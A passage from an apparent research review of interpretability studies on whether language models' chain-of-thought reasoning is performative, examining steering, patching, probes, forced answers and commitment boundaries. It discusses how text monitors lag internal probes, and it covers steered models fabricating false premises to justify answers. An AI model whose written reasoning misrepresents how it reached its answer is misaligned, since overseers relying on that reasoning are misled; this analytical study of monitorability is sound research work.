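In a follow-up from November 2026, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, turn successful patches into a way of steering the model. They use the same two models on 25 tasks, including GSM8K. For each question, they patch every token's activation from the trace into the direct run and sort the activations by whether the answer is correct. If c⁺ is the average of the successful activations and c⁻ the average of the failed ones, the direction for that question is

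d = c⁺ − 0.5 c⁻, rescaled to the length of c⁺.

They then rotate the activation at the end of the direct prompt until it points along d, keeping its original length. They do this once, before the model writes anything.

| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama tokens | Qwen accuracy | Qwen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 46% | 1 | 52% | 1 |
| Reasoning prompt | 69% | 197 | 77% | 245 |
| Direct prompt, question's own direction | 85% | 19 | 86% | 19 |
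| Direct prompt, direction averaged over the task | 46% | 8 | 50% | 15 |

Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that, for most questions, some direction leads the model to the correct answer by a much shorter route than ordinary reasoning. However, finding this direction requires the correct answer. They trained a model to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but its predictions did not raise accuracy.

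The labels may also build the correct answer into the direction. In 22 of the 25 tasks, the model chooses between two answers or among a few lettered options. If the correct answer is "yes", the successful activations are those that made the model answer "yes", and the failed ones mostly made it answer "no". The difference between them could then simply push the model towards "yes", even if the model did not know which answer was correct.

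The results with c⁻ alone fit this explanation. When the researchers pointed Llama's activation towards c⁻, the model correctly answered only 7% of true-or-false logic questions and 5% of StrategyQA's factual ones. A model that had only lost information should get about half of them right. Scores this low suggest that c⁻ pushed the model towards the wrong answer, though some outputs may have contained no readable answer. A direction averaged over many questions would also be useless for choosing an answer, because the correct answer differs from question to question.

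Arithmetic is different because the model has to produce a number, and steering along the direction often led it to write a short calculation. In one GSM8K problem, Ali has $21 and receives half of Leila's $100. Llama answered 121 when asked directly, but when steered it wrote 21 + 50 and got 71. Its steered outputs on GSM8K averaged 39 tokens, compared with 179 for ordinary reasoning.

The averaged direction also raised Llama's accuracy on arithmetic, from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on long arithmetic expressions. It didn't raise either model's accuracy by more than ten percentage points on any other task. A direction shared by many problems can't contain the answer to each one, so it probably makes the model more likely to start calculating.

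### Steering the model before it reasons

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, look for an answer in the activations before the trace begins. They tested five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logical deductions, social norms and sports.

At the last token before the reasoning, they averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

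w = average(yes) − average(no).

For each new question, they measured how closely the activation pointed along w. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task, this score separated the questions the model would later answer "yes" from those it would answer "no" with an AUROC above 0.9. The score did worse on logical deduction (AUROC 0.69 to 0.88), the task where reasoning generally improved accuracy most. The models presumably worked out more of those answers while writing their reasoning.

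A score that predicts the answer might not influence it, so Cox and colleagues also steered the models. On questions that a model had answered correctly, they added αw to its activations at every token it generated, with α negative to push towards "no". Steering often changed the answer, and in every combination it did so more often than adding a random vector of the same length at right angles to w. They needed this control because a badly disrupted model that guesses between two options will change about half of its answers, and large random vectors did approach that level.

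The steered traces fell into several groups. In some, the model invented a false premise to support its new answer. One model first said correctly that Lionel Messi is a footballer, but called him a basketball player when steered towards "yes". In other traces, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. In a trace about fruit prices, the model said that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

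These two patterns suggest that steering changed the answer in different ways. An invented premise could itself have led the model to the wrong conclusion, in which case the steering acted through the text. A conclusion that contradicts its premises must have another cause. But the researchers also steered the tokens that state the answer, so they may just have pushed the model towards "yes" or "no" at the end. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. Their experiment does not settle whether w represents a decision the model had already made.

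There is also evidence that any early decision was open to change, even when the answer was easy to predict. Activations before the reasoning predicted the answers to the anachronism questions almost perfectly, but when Cox and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with a version containing a mistake, the answer changed in 52–78% of cases.

In *Are Language Models Aware of the Road Not Taken?* (November 2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues found that steering during reasoning was easier at tokens where the models were more uncertain about the outcome. They suggest that steering works best before the model has committed to an answer.

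Some of this relationship would arise even if steering had the same internal effect everywhere. Suppose steering reduces the log-odds of an answer, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1. An answer with a probability of 50% would fall to 27%, but one at 98% would fall only to 95%. To show that commitment makes the activations themselves harder to change, researchers would have to measure the effect in log-odds, because the answer would also flip less often if it simply had a higher probability before steering.

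### Putting an activation into words

Patching can also translate an activation into text. In *Patchscopes* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues describe a general method that uses a target prompt designed to make the model express what the activation represents. The prompt might contain several words, each followed by a copy of itself, and end with a placeholder. The experimenter replaces the activation at the placeholder with one saved from another run. If the model continues the pattern, the word it writes is a reading of the saved activation.

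In the 17 × 24 example, an experimenter could save an activation just after "17 × 20 = 340" and insert it into such a prompt. Unlike the GSM8K prompts, this one would not contain the problem, so the model could not solve it again from the text. If the model wrote 408, it either guessed or got the number, or enough information to calculate it, from the activation.

Even so, the activation might contain 17 × 24 rather than 408. The layers above the patch could do part of the multiplication, and the model would get another forward pass with each token it wrote. If the model wrote 340, 408 might still be present elsewhere in the network or in a form that the prompt did not bring out. The result could also depend on the wording of the target prompt, much as a forced answer depends on its suffix.

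A language model will usually write something plausible whatever the experimenter inserts. To show that the text describes the saved activation, the experimenter would need to compare it with what the model writes for activations from unrelated questions and for random vectors.

### When the intervention changes the computation

Dura and colleagues point out that changing activations can disrupt a model's normal computation, and that researchers might mistake the disruption for a meaningful effect. A patch also combines activations that didn't occur together in either run. In the GSM8K experiments, the last token's activation came from a trace, while the activations at all earlier tokens came from a prompt that forbade reasoning. The model may respond to this mixture using a process that it doesn't use in either run.

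Steering can push activations well outside their usual range. At every token, Cox and colleagues added the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" questions, multiplied by a factor α. They planned to use magnitudes of α from 2 to 20. As α increased, the models more often produced text without a readable answer, so some of the sweeps had to end early.

The reasoning also got worse. Another language model judged the traces that had ended in a changed answer. In a random sample of 200 of its judgements, 108 traces had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, 47 had only the false premise, and 40 had only the faulty conclusion. Cox and colleagues argue that the coherent false arguments are evidence against a general breakdown. But more than half of this sample had both faults, so the intervention probably did some general damage as well.

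The number of times researchers intervene can matter as much as the size of the change. When Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated one activation fully towards c⁺, Llama's accuracy rose to 80%. When they repeated the rotation at every token Llama generated, accuracy fell to 6%. The model could apparently continue the calculation after a single rotation, but not after repeated ones.

Their other checks are more reassuring. Accuracy rose steadily as they rotated the activation further towards d, from 54% at a quarter of the way to 71% at half and 85% at three-quarters. Inserting d at between half and four times its usual length changed accuracy by only a few percentage points. A result that depended on pushing the model into an extreme state would probably be more sensitive to length. But using the correct answer to choose the direction remains a concern.

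A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Cox and colleagues could predict the answers of GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, to anachronism questions from its early activations with an AUROC above 0.9. Yet steering changed those answers hardly more often than random changes to the activations did. They suggest that the model relies more on its written reasoning. The model might also have used another copy of the information, or they might have steered at the wrong layer.

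Controls can rule out some of these explanations. Random vectors test whether general disruption produces the same effect, and activations from another question test whether a general push to reason does. Swapping in a specific value, as in the change from 340 to 510, tests whether the later steps use the patched activation in the expected way.

Even with these controls, the output after a patch is not a direct reading of the original state, because the experimenter has replaced part of that state. To infer what the model favoured at the prefix, researchers have to assume that the same process operated in the unaltered run. That assumption is more plausible when the patch is small and the answer changes as they predicted, and much less plausible when they chose the patch from thousands because it gave the correct answer.

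## Does an answer decoded from activations show that the model has decided?

A probe reads activations recorded while the model reasons as usual, so it does not disturb the run. Forcing an answer changes the text the model continues from, and patching changes its activations. *Measuring Beliefs of Language Models During Chain of Thought* objects that a forcing prompt takes the model far outside the state in which it wrote the trace, a problem that probes avoid. But a probe learns to predict whatever researchers train it to predict. If they train it on the final answer, a correct prediction does not necessarily mean that the model has already decided.

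### Linear probes and attention probes

To train a probe for the final answer, researchers label each trace with the answer it ended in. The simplest version is a linear probe, which uses the activation h at a single token. It has a list of weights w for each possible answer, and its prediction is

P(a | h) = exp(wₐ · h) / Σ exp(wₐ′ · h), summed over every option a′.

An attention probe uses every token up to the cut. It learns a vector q that scores each activation hᵢ, and it averages the activations using the weights

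αᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σ exp(q · hⱼ), summed over every token j so far.

It then predicts the answer from this average. An informative token can receive a large weight wherever it occurs in the trace.

### A forecast of the ending

Traces that share a prefix can end in different answers. If a probe gives answer a the probability p(a) at prefix x, its average training loss over continuations from that prefix is

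−Σ R(a | x) · log p(a), summed over every answer a.

This is lowest when p equals R, so a perfect probe for the final answer would reproduce the resampled distribution. In the 17 × 24 example, it would give 408 a probability of 0.95 just after "17 × 20 = 340", whether the model had already worked out 408 or was only almost certain to work it out later.

Real probes are much more limited, which makes their successes more informative. A linear probe cannot multiply 17 by 24, so if it predicted the answers to new multiplication problems, the network would probably have done most of the multiplication already.

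Multiple-choice and yes-or-no answers are easier for a probe to predict, because it may succeed using information that falls short of an answer. Cox and colleagues found that the words most closely associated with their probe directions tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism questions, rather than the answer labels. The researchers suggest calling such a concept the model's "pre-committed answer" if an observer could infer the answer from it. By a stricter standard, a model could represent a sentence as odd without having decided how to answer a question about it.

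### Three readings of the same traces

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana and colleagues, March 2026) compared probes with two other readings on two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a cleaned-up version of the MMLU exam, and from the harder GPQA-Diamond.

They trained one attention probe per layer on random prefixes of MMLU traces, so that the probes would work at any point in a trace, and reported results from the best layer. To force an answer, they closed the reasoning and opened an answer field where the model only had to fill in a letter. For the third reading, they gave a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the text so far. The target for all three was the model's own final answer, whether or not it was correct.

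On MMLU, probes and forced answers matched the final answer far more often than the monitor did early in the trace. R1's best probe matched the final answer 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions, and beat chance while the model was still processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved gradually. The best MMLU probe for each model, applied to GPQA-Diamond without further training, averaged 67.8% for R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS.

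One MMLU question asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe on R1's activations gave option B more than 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The monitor could not have detected this early lead from the text. But its prompt told it to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, and that instruction may explain some of its lag behind the probe on other questions.

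### What the performativity rate measures

Boppana and colleagues summarise the difference between the tasks with a performativity rate. They fit smooth curves to the probe's and the monitor's accuracy over the trace, measure both slopes in steps of 5% of the trace's length, and average the absolute difference between them.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
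|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A rate near zero means that the monitor and the probe improved at about the same pace. Let g(t) be the probe's accuracy minus the monitor's after a fraction t of the trace. If this gap shrinks steadily and the slopes are per whole trace, the rate is simply

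g(0) − g(1).

R1's 0.417 would then mean the monitor narrowed its accuracy gap with the probe by about 42 percentage points between the beginning and the end. A monitor that stayed 30 points behind throughout would score zero. A low rate therefore does not prove the text kept pace with the activations, and readers also need the accuracy curves to judge that.

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for R1 and much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on GPQA-Diamond is about half its rate on MMLU.

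### Why single-token probes failed

Linear probes on R1 averaged 31.9% accuracy on MMLU, barely above the 28% that Boppana and colleagues treat as chance. They conclude that the model does not encode its answer in a consistent form at every token. An attention probe can find the particular tokens where the answer is encoded.

The failure on R1 is compatible with Cox and colleagues' success with linear probes. They applied their probes at one fixed position, the last token before the reasoning, while the failure on R1 was at arbitrary positions in a long trace.

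The linear probes' low scores might also be partly due to poor training. Boppana and colleagues chose the learning rate and other settings by testing attention probes, then used the same settings for the linear probes. The settings mattered, since even the attention probe scored only about 25.5% with a learning rate a hundred times smaller.

### Where probes and forced answers differ

When R1's probe and forced answer disagreed early in an MMLU trace, the forced answer matched the final answer more often. This advantage faded as the trace went on. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, the probe did better when the two disagreed. On GPQA-Diamond, the forced answer did better for both models, perhaps because the probes were trained only on MMLU.

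A forced answer uses all the model's layers and the extra forward passes run after the reasoning is cut off, while a probe uses only one layer's existing activations. If an early forced answer outperforms the probe, those extra passes may be the reason.

Boppana and colleagues found a different pattern in four smaller models distilled from R1, meaning trained on its outputs. In the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, probes were more accurate than forced answers throughout the trace. In those with 14 and 32 billion, the two methods were similarly accurate at first, but forced answers became less accurate in the second half. The researchers suggest that these models answered from whatever calculation they were in the middle of.

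Average probe accuracy on MMLU rose with model size, from 55.4% for the smallest distilled model to 73.4% for the largest and 88.0% for R1 itself. The smallest model's probe stayed near chance at first and improved sharply only in the second half. Larger models probably recall more of the answers immediately. The comparison is not perfectly controlled because the distilled models' probes used different training settings and many of the 14-billion-parameter model's probes failed to learn.

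### Does backtracking track a change of answer?

If a model writes "Wait" while a probe's confidence in its answer stays high, the doubt might be only for show. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini label three kinds of turning point: backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They called a trace highly confident if the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. Of R1's 522 MMLU traces, 215 met this criterion.

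The confident traces had 0.020 turning points per paragraph, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points reflect real uncertainty. The evidence supports a link between turning points and uncertainty across whole traces, but the confident traces still had around half as many turning points as the others. They may also have come from easier questions, which would give the model fewer reasons to reconsider.

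The timing was less clear. The researchers checked whether a turning point followed within ten steps of a jump of at least 20 percentage points in the probe's leading probability. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, a reconsideration followed 59% of jumps, but one also appeared in 35% of windows without a jump. R1 showed a similar pattern on MMLU. Neither model showed it on GPQA-Diamond, and the results changed substantially with the window size and the minimum jump size.

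In individual traces, the probe's prediction can still change along with the written reasoning. On a question about Python, the probe on R1 first predicted the answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. This case is easy to interpret, but the averages are mixed and don't show whether the activations or the words generally change first.

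### Stopping when the probe is confident

For saving tokens, a good forecast is enough. A service can stop the model once the probe reaches a chosen confidence and return the probe's answer. With a threshold of 95%, Boppana and colleagues report these results:

| Result | R1 on MMLU | R1 on GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS on MMLU | GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens saved | 67.7% | 33.4% | 61.3% | 26.1% |
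| Accuracy relative to the full run | 96.7% | 100.8% | 94.9% | 98.2% |

R1's probe was well calibrated, meaning its confidence was close to how often it was right. GPT-OSS's probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. The savings from stopping early do not depend on whether the model has decided anything. If 95% of continuations would end in B, a service loses little accuracy by returning B, even if the model has not yet done the reasoning that leads to it.

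### What the question alone predicts

A probe can also succeed by detecting the kind of question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) recommends comparing every probe with a simple classifier that uses only features of the prompt, such as its length, subject and keywords. On this view, a probe's success is evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that the probe beats that classifier. Otherwise, the activations may merely encode the prompt, "which encodes the answer".

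Bulut shows how large this issue can be for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. He predicted the success of each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This predictor never uses the trace, yet its AUROC was 0.873, within the range that studies of internal probes report.

AUROC compares pairs of traces, here one successful and one not. Bulut separates the pairs that come from one problem from those that come from two:

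AUROC = λ · (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between problems),

where λ is the share of pairs from the same problem. With one trace per problem, λ is zero, so the score cannot show whether the probe has learned anything about a particular attempt. In a reconstruction of an earlier study, Bulut's probe scored 0.849 across problems after only four tokens of output. On 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, the same probe scored 0.496 within problems, which is no better than chance.

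Activations may still carry some information about the attempt. A probe that Bulut trained to compare attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies an unusual kind of model that reuses its layers in a loop. It finds that question features predict correctness across questions about as well as activations do, but that activations still help to distinguish two answers to the same question.

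Boppana and colleagues predict which answer the model will give, not whether it will be right, so Bulut's figures do not transfer directly to their work. A similar question still arises. Another capable model, given only the question, would often match R1's final answer on MMLU because both would be right. A small attention probe contains no knowledge of history or Python, so its success suggests that R1 has made the relevant knowledge easy to extract. But *Reasoning Theater* has no question-only baseline, so it does not show how much of the probe's success comes from surface features of the questions.

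A stricter test would take questions that R1 answers differently in different runs and check whether the probe can predict each run's answer. Before the first token of the trace, all runs on a question have the same activations, so the probe makes the same prediction for each of them and cannot detect a decision that varies from run to run.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) gives an example with a text-only baseline. The task is to decide whether an assistant should speak at a given moment in a group conversation. The table shows AUROCs for two versions of Qwen3-8B.

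| Version and position | Probe | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model, before its reasoning | 0.664 | 0.631 |
| Reasoning model, after its reasoning | 0.976 | – |
| Version trained to answer directly, at the prompt | 0.997 | 0.621 |

The last row shows that a probe can find a decision at the prompt when the model makes one there. This makes the near-failure in the first row stronger evidence that the reasoning model had not yet chosen. The second row is harder to interpret because the text may already state the choice by the end of the reasoning. Mendi and Bent warn that a late probe may just recover what the model has written.

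### What shuffled labels can rule out

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. They take this as evidence that their real probe reads out an answer instead of computing one, but the control cannot show how much of the computation the probe does itself. Random labels have no connection with the questions, so even a probe capable of a lot of computation could not learn from them how to answer new questions. The control can reveal a leak between the training and test data or an advantage from common answer letters.

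Varying the size of the probe is a more direct check. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained four probes to predict the final answer before a model wrote any reasoning, the largest with 6.3 million parameters. Accuracy on the training questions rose with probe size from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new questions stayed between 16% and 19%, about chance. The larger probes had memorised their training data without finding anything that generalised.

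### The word the model is about to write

Han and colleagues designed their main experiment to test another explanation for why an answer probe succeeds. A model that is about to write "B" must have information about B in its activations, since the next token depends on them. If B is also the final answer, a probe could succeed by detecting the next word, even if the model is only discussing B as one possibility.

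The usual evaluation has only one target, so it cannot show whether a probe is predicting the next candidate the model will name or its final answer. Han and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of small probe separately on each target, at the same positions.

Their synthetic task, DecisionDepth, asks the model to follow short chains of rules that lead to one of several candidates. Every candidate appears once in the problem in the same role, so superficial cues don't reveal the answer. When asked to write out its reasoning, Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the problems. Han and colleagues used only correct traces and took the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, provided it had not yet named the right one. At these positions, the next candidate the model names always differs from its final answer.

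| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

The chance level is higher for the next candidate because it is never the right answer, which leaves one fewer option. To compare the targets, Han and colleagues subtract chance from each score and then take the difference. For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

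(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) ≈ 0.70.

The probe could decode the final answer mainly just before the model wrote it. Its accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. If the model had reached a decision and kept it in the same form, the same probe should have remained able to decode it.

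### Planted signals

The probe for the final answer might have failed because it was too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues added the vector for the correct candidate to the activations and trained the probe again. With the vector at full strength, the probe recovered the answer 97.5% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B. It scored 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at about a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% without the vector.

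The probe could therefore detect quite a faint signal of this kind, but the model might represent the answer differently from the planted vector. For Llama, the score without a planted signal was 24.0%, higher than the 21.7% with the weakest planted signal, so a faint natural signal could also be present.

Qwen3.5-4B's 22.1% was also slightly above chance. It fell short of the demanding threshold Han and colleagues had set in advance, but would narrowly pass a conventional one-sided test. The experiment shows a large difference between the two targets, but not that information about the final answer was absent.

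### The order reverses on MMLU

Han and colleagues then tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with thinking turned on, using the same kind of attention probe as *Reasoning Theater*. They used every position in the reasoning where the next option letter the model mentioned, within 64 tokens, differed from its final answer. They measured how much better each probe did than always choosing the most common letter.

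In one layer, the final-answer probe beat this baseline by 62.8 percentage points, and the next-mention probe by 23.0. A later layer gave similar results. Even before the model had mentioned any letter, the probe beat the baseline by 40.2 points. Neither an earlier mention nor the coming one can explain the probe's success in that part of the trace.

The probe also predicted the model's answer when that answer was wrong. On 102 such questions, it predicted the model's letter 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5%. A probe that had learned only to recognise correct answers would have predicted the correct letter more often than the model's. Some of the probe's success may still come from the text itself, since the final letter had already appeared there by some of these positions.

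The final answer stays the same throughout a trace, so the probe can succeed with one constant prediction per question. The next mention keeps changing, and even someone who knew the best single letter for each question would predict it only 57.7% of the time by repeating that letter. The difference between 62.8 and 23.0 therefore doesn't measure how much information the model holds about each target.

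### The comparison that could not be completed

The two experiments differ in the model, the task, the positions, the probe and whether the model used its thinking mode. Han and colleagues tried to separate some of these factors by testing both Qwen models on both tasks with the same method.

On DecisionDepth, the probes for the next mention did not train reliably. For Qwen3.5-4B, only two of twelve improved on their training data. For Qwen3-8B, one probe in each layer ended training with a higher loss than it began with. Han and colleagues reported no accuracies for these cases. We can't infer what the activations contain from a probe that fails to learn its training data, and a simpler probe had already predicted the next mention easily in the first experiment.

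In the remaining case, Qwen3.5-4B on MMLU, the final answer was also easier to predict than the next mention, by 35.6 percentage points in one layer. This result is exploratory because the researchers changed the rules for this case after a training check failed. If it holds up, the choice of model alone cannot explain the reversal, since Qwen3.5-4B showed the opposite order on DecisionDepth. The task, the positions, the probe and the thinking mode remain possible explanations.

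### Does the model use what a probe finds?

A model can hold decodable information that does not control its output in the way researchers expect. Dalton found that probes could recover the carries in long additions from a 7-billion-parameter model's activations. He then tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1 by replacing activations, in problems where this should change exactly one digit of the answer. In 64 test pairs, direct patching never produced the predicted answer. A method that learns which part of the activation to swap produced it in 12.5% of cases at best. Dalton notes that he may have intervened in the wrong place or that the model may not represent carries as he assumed.

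Han and colleagues' attempt to steer along their probe's direction also failed its preliminary check, because it changed none of 400 answers. They then ran an exploratory state swap on DecisionDepth. When Qwen3.5-4B was about to name candidate B, they replaced the whole activation at one layer with the activation from just before it named another candidate, C, elsewhere in the same trace.

| Replacement activation | Model names C next | Model names B next |
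|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position in the trace | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From just before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap usually changed which candidate the model named next, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of the traces, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

The swap's effect on the next mention is close to what one would expect, because the activation just before a word has to carry what the later layers need to produce that word. The lack of effect on the final answer is more interesting, because it suggests that naming a candidate was a passing step in the reasoning and that the model could name a different one without changing its conclusion. But the model could also have recovered from the swap by working through the rules again, since they were still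 in the prompt. Han and colleagues had not fixed in advance how small an effect would count as none, so they do not claim that the final answer is independent of the swapped activation.

### Why both findings can hold

The tasks may account for much of the difference. Many MMLU questions require the model to recall a fact, so it can have a good candidate answer before it writes anything. DecisionDepth requires the model to apply one rule to the result of another, and the final candidate may not be available until it has done so.

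*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast across 12 tasks, using a small adapter trained to predict the final answer from one token's activation. In one task, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The adapter's accuracy stayed around 50% until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. A model that counts one digit at a time can't have computed the answer before then, since the last digit can still change it. On simpler tasks, Xu and colleagues found some early information about the answer, which they describe as a rough gist rather than a worked-out plan.

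An early answer on MMLU and a late one on DecisionDepth are therefore compatible. Han and colleagues also found early readings in their own MMLU experiment, and their results do not overturn those in *Reasoning Theater*. But they show that when an answer probe succeeds just before the model names a candidate, it may be detecting the upcoming word rather than the final answer. To rule this out, researchers can train a second probe to predict the next candidate mentioned, or test the first probe at positions where that candidate differs from the final answer.

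Even a probe that passes these tests only predicts where the trace will end. The model might have settled on that answer, or it might only lean towards it and could still change. In the Python example, the probe's confidence in the wrong option was about 90% until the model identified which version of the language the question was about.

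## Do these readings show that later reasoning has no effect on the answer?

When a probe or a forced answer matches the final answer early in a trace, it is tempting to conclude that the rest of the trace was for show. That conclusion combines three separate claims:

- The prefix is enough for the model to give its final answer.
- The later text did not change the answer.
- The later text could not have changed the answer.

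Suppose the model in the 17 × 24 example has written 408 and then checks it another way: 20 × 24 = 480, 3 × 24 = 72, and 480 − 72 = 408. The check doesn't change the answer, because the model would have answered 408 without it. But if the model had written 418 by mistake, the same check could have led it to the right answer.

A high F(408) at the prefix shows that the prefix is enough for the model to answer 408 when forced. If F(408) stays high at every later cut, the later text did not change the forced answer. An R(408) near 1 shows that the model is unlikely to write a continuation that ends in a different answer. It doesn't show what the check would do after a mistake, and researchers have to alter the text to find that out.

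Some definitions of the commitment point also rule out later changes by definition. Datta and colleagues place it at the last change in the forced answer, so their informative result is how early it comes.

### How often rechecking changes an answer

Models rarely revise an answer once they have written one. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that more than 90% of reflections, the passages that follow a first candidate answer, either confirm a correct answer or repeat a wrong one. Reflection can still be useful in the remaining cases, where the answer changes.

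According to *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), full reasoning also often reproduces a wrong answer that the model gave before reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports that a wrong first step is usually followed by a wrong final answer, and that models write about as much after a sufficient first step as after a wrong one. Hard questions may cause both the wrong first step and the wrong answer, so the correlation does not prove that the first step caused the wrong answer.

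*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimates how much each reasoning step contributes causally to the final answer. More than 30% of the steps that the model Kimi-K2.6 wrote on mathematics problems scored 0.005 or less. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved performance. Removing many steps at once is a useful test, since one step may look dispensable only because another repeats its content.

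Reasoning text can change an answer even when that answer was predictable from the start. Cox and colleagues showed this by giving models reasoning that contained a mistake.

### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, published in June, argue that reasoning after a certain sentence is "epiphenomenal", meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it. They force an answer after every sentence and record the model's confidence p. The rise in confidence from sentence i is

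Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁,

and the commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise.

They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. In 3,119 MATH-500 traces from GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13–23% of the trace for Gemma and 43–68% for GPT-OSS-20B, depending on the task. Its position varied more with the model than with task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues had found a large difference between easy and hard questions. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full trace.

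The text before the boundary often contained real changes of direction. In many traces, the model was briefly confident of a different answer, and these traces were longer than the others, at 688 tokens compared with 306. Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about equally often before and after the boundary, so these words did not help locate it.

The largest rise may sometimes occur at the sentence that first states the answer, because the model can then copy it. In that case, an early boundary would mean that the model wrote its answer early and spent the rest of the trace checking it, which would not require a hidden decision.

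### Changing the numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong numbers in the text, using only GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025. They shifted a random share of the numbers up or down by 1 to 5, then forced an answer and checked whether it still matched the original.

| Numbers changed | Answer survives changes before the boundary | Answer survives changes after the boundary |
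|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The altered text changed the answer in 28% of runs, which does not fit well with their conclusion that the later reasoning has "little to no impact" on the answer. The unaltered prefix alone reproduced the original answer in every trace they kept, so a model that ignored the later text should have given the original answer in every run, rather than in 72% of them.

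The result shows that later text can change the answer, although the original later text may have had no effect because it agreed with what the prefix already implied. The altered text may have changed the answer partly because the model copied its numbers, which were the last ones it read before it had to answer.

The two columns also come from different tests. When the researchers altered numbers before the boundary, they deleted everything after it, so the model had only the damaged prefix. When they altered later numbers, the model still had the intact prefix, which they already knew was enough. A matched test would damage the prefix and keep the original later text. If the answer then survived much more often than 27% of the time, the later text would evidently help preserve it.

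### Which traces the study kept

Scalena and colleagues excluded traces for questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning. They also kept only traces over which confidence in the correct answer rose by at least 0.5.

These rules exclude the questions on which the model commits earliest. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions immediately and settles on an answer halfway through the trace for the other 40. The average commitment point is 20% of the way through the trace for all 100 questions, but 50% for the 40 that remain. The share of unnecessary text across all questions could therefore be larger than the study's figures suggest.

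The same rules make later reasoning look less harmful. If a model had the right answer halfway through and later reasoning led it to a wrong one, its confidence in the right answer would be low at the end, and the trace would fail the 0.5 requirement. The study therefore leaves out the cases where later text did the most damage. The rules also require a large rise in confidence, so every remaining trace contains one.

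Another rule drops traces in which different answers begin with the same token, because a single-token probability can't distinguish those answers. It removed about 9% of traces overall but 57% of Gemma's on AIME 2025, which would leave 39 of 90.

### Comparing a readout with the text, step by step

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (May 2026), Li, Yang and colleagues ask whether the correct answer becomes readable from the activations at the same time as it appears in the text. They tested nine models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. Their main tool is the logit lens, which converts activations from intermediate layers into token probabilities using the calculation normally applied to the last layer. They count the model as committed when the correct answer's probability exceeds 0.3.

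The readout and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task, to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Pro. Low agreement does not always mean that the model decided early, because on MMLU-Pro the text generally contained the answer before the readout detected it. Agreement is perfect if neither the readout nor the text ever reaches the correct answer.

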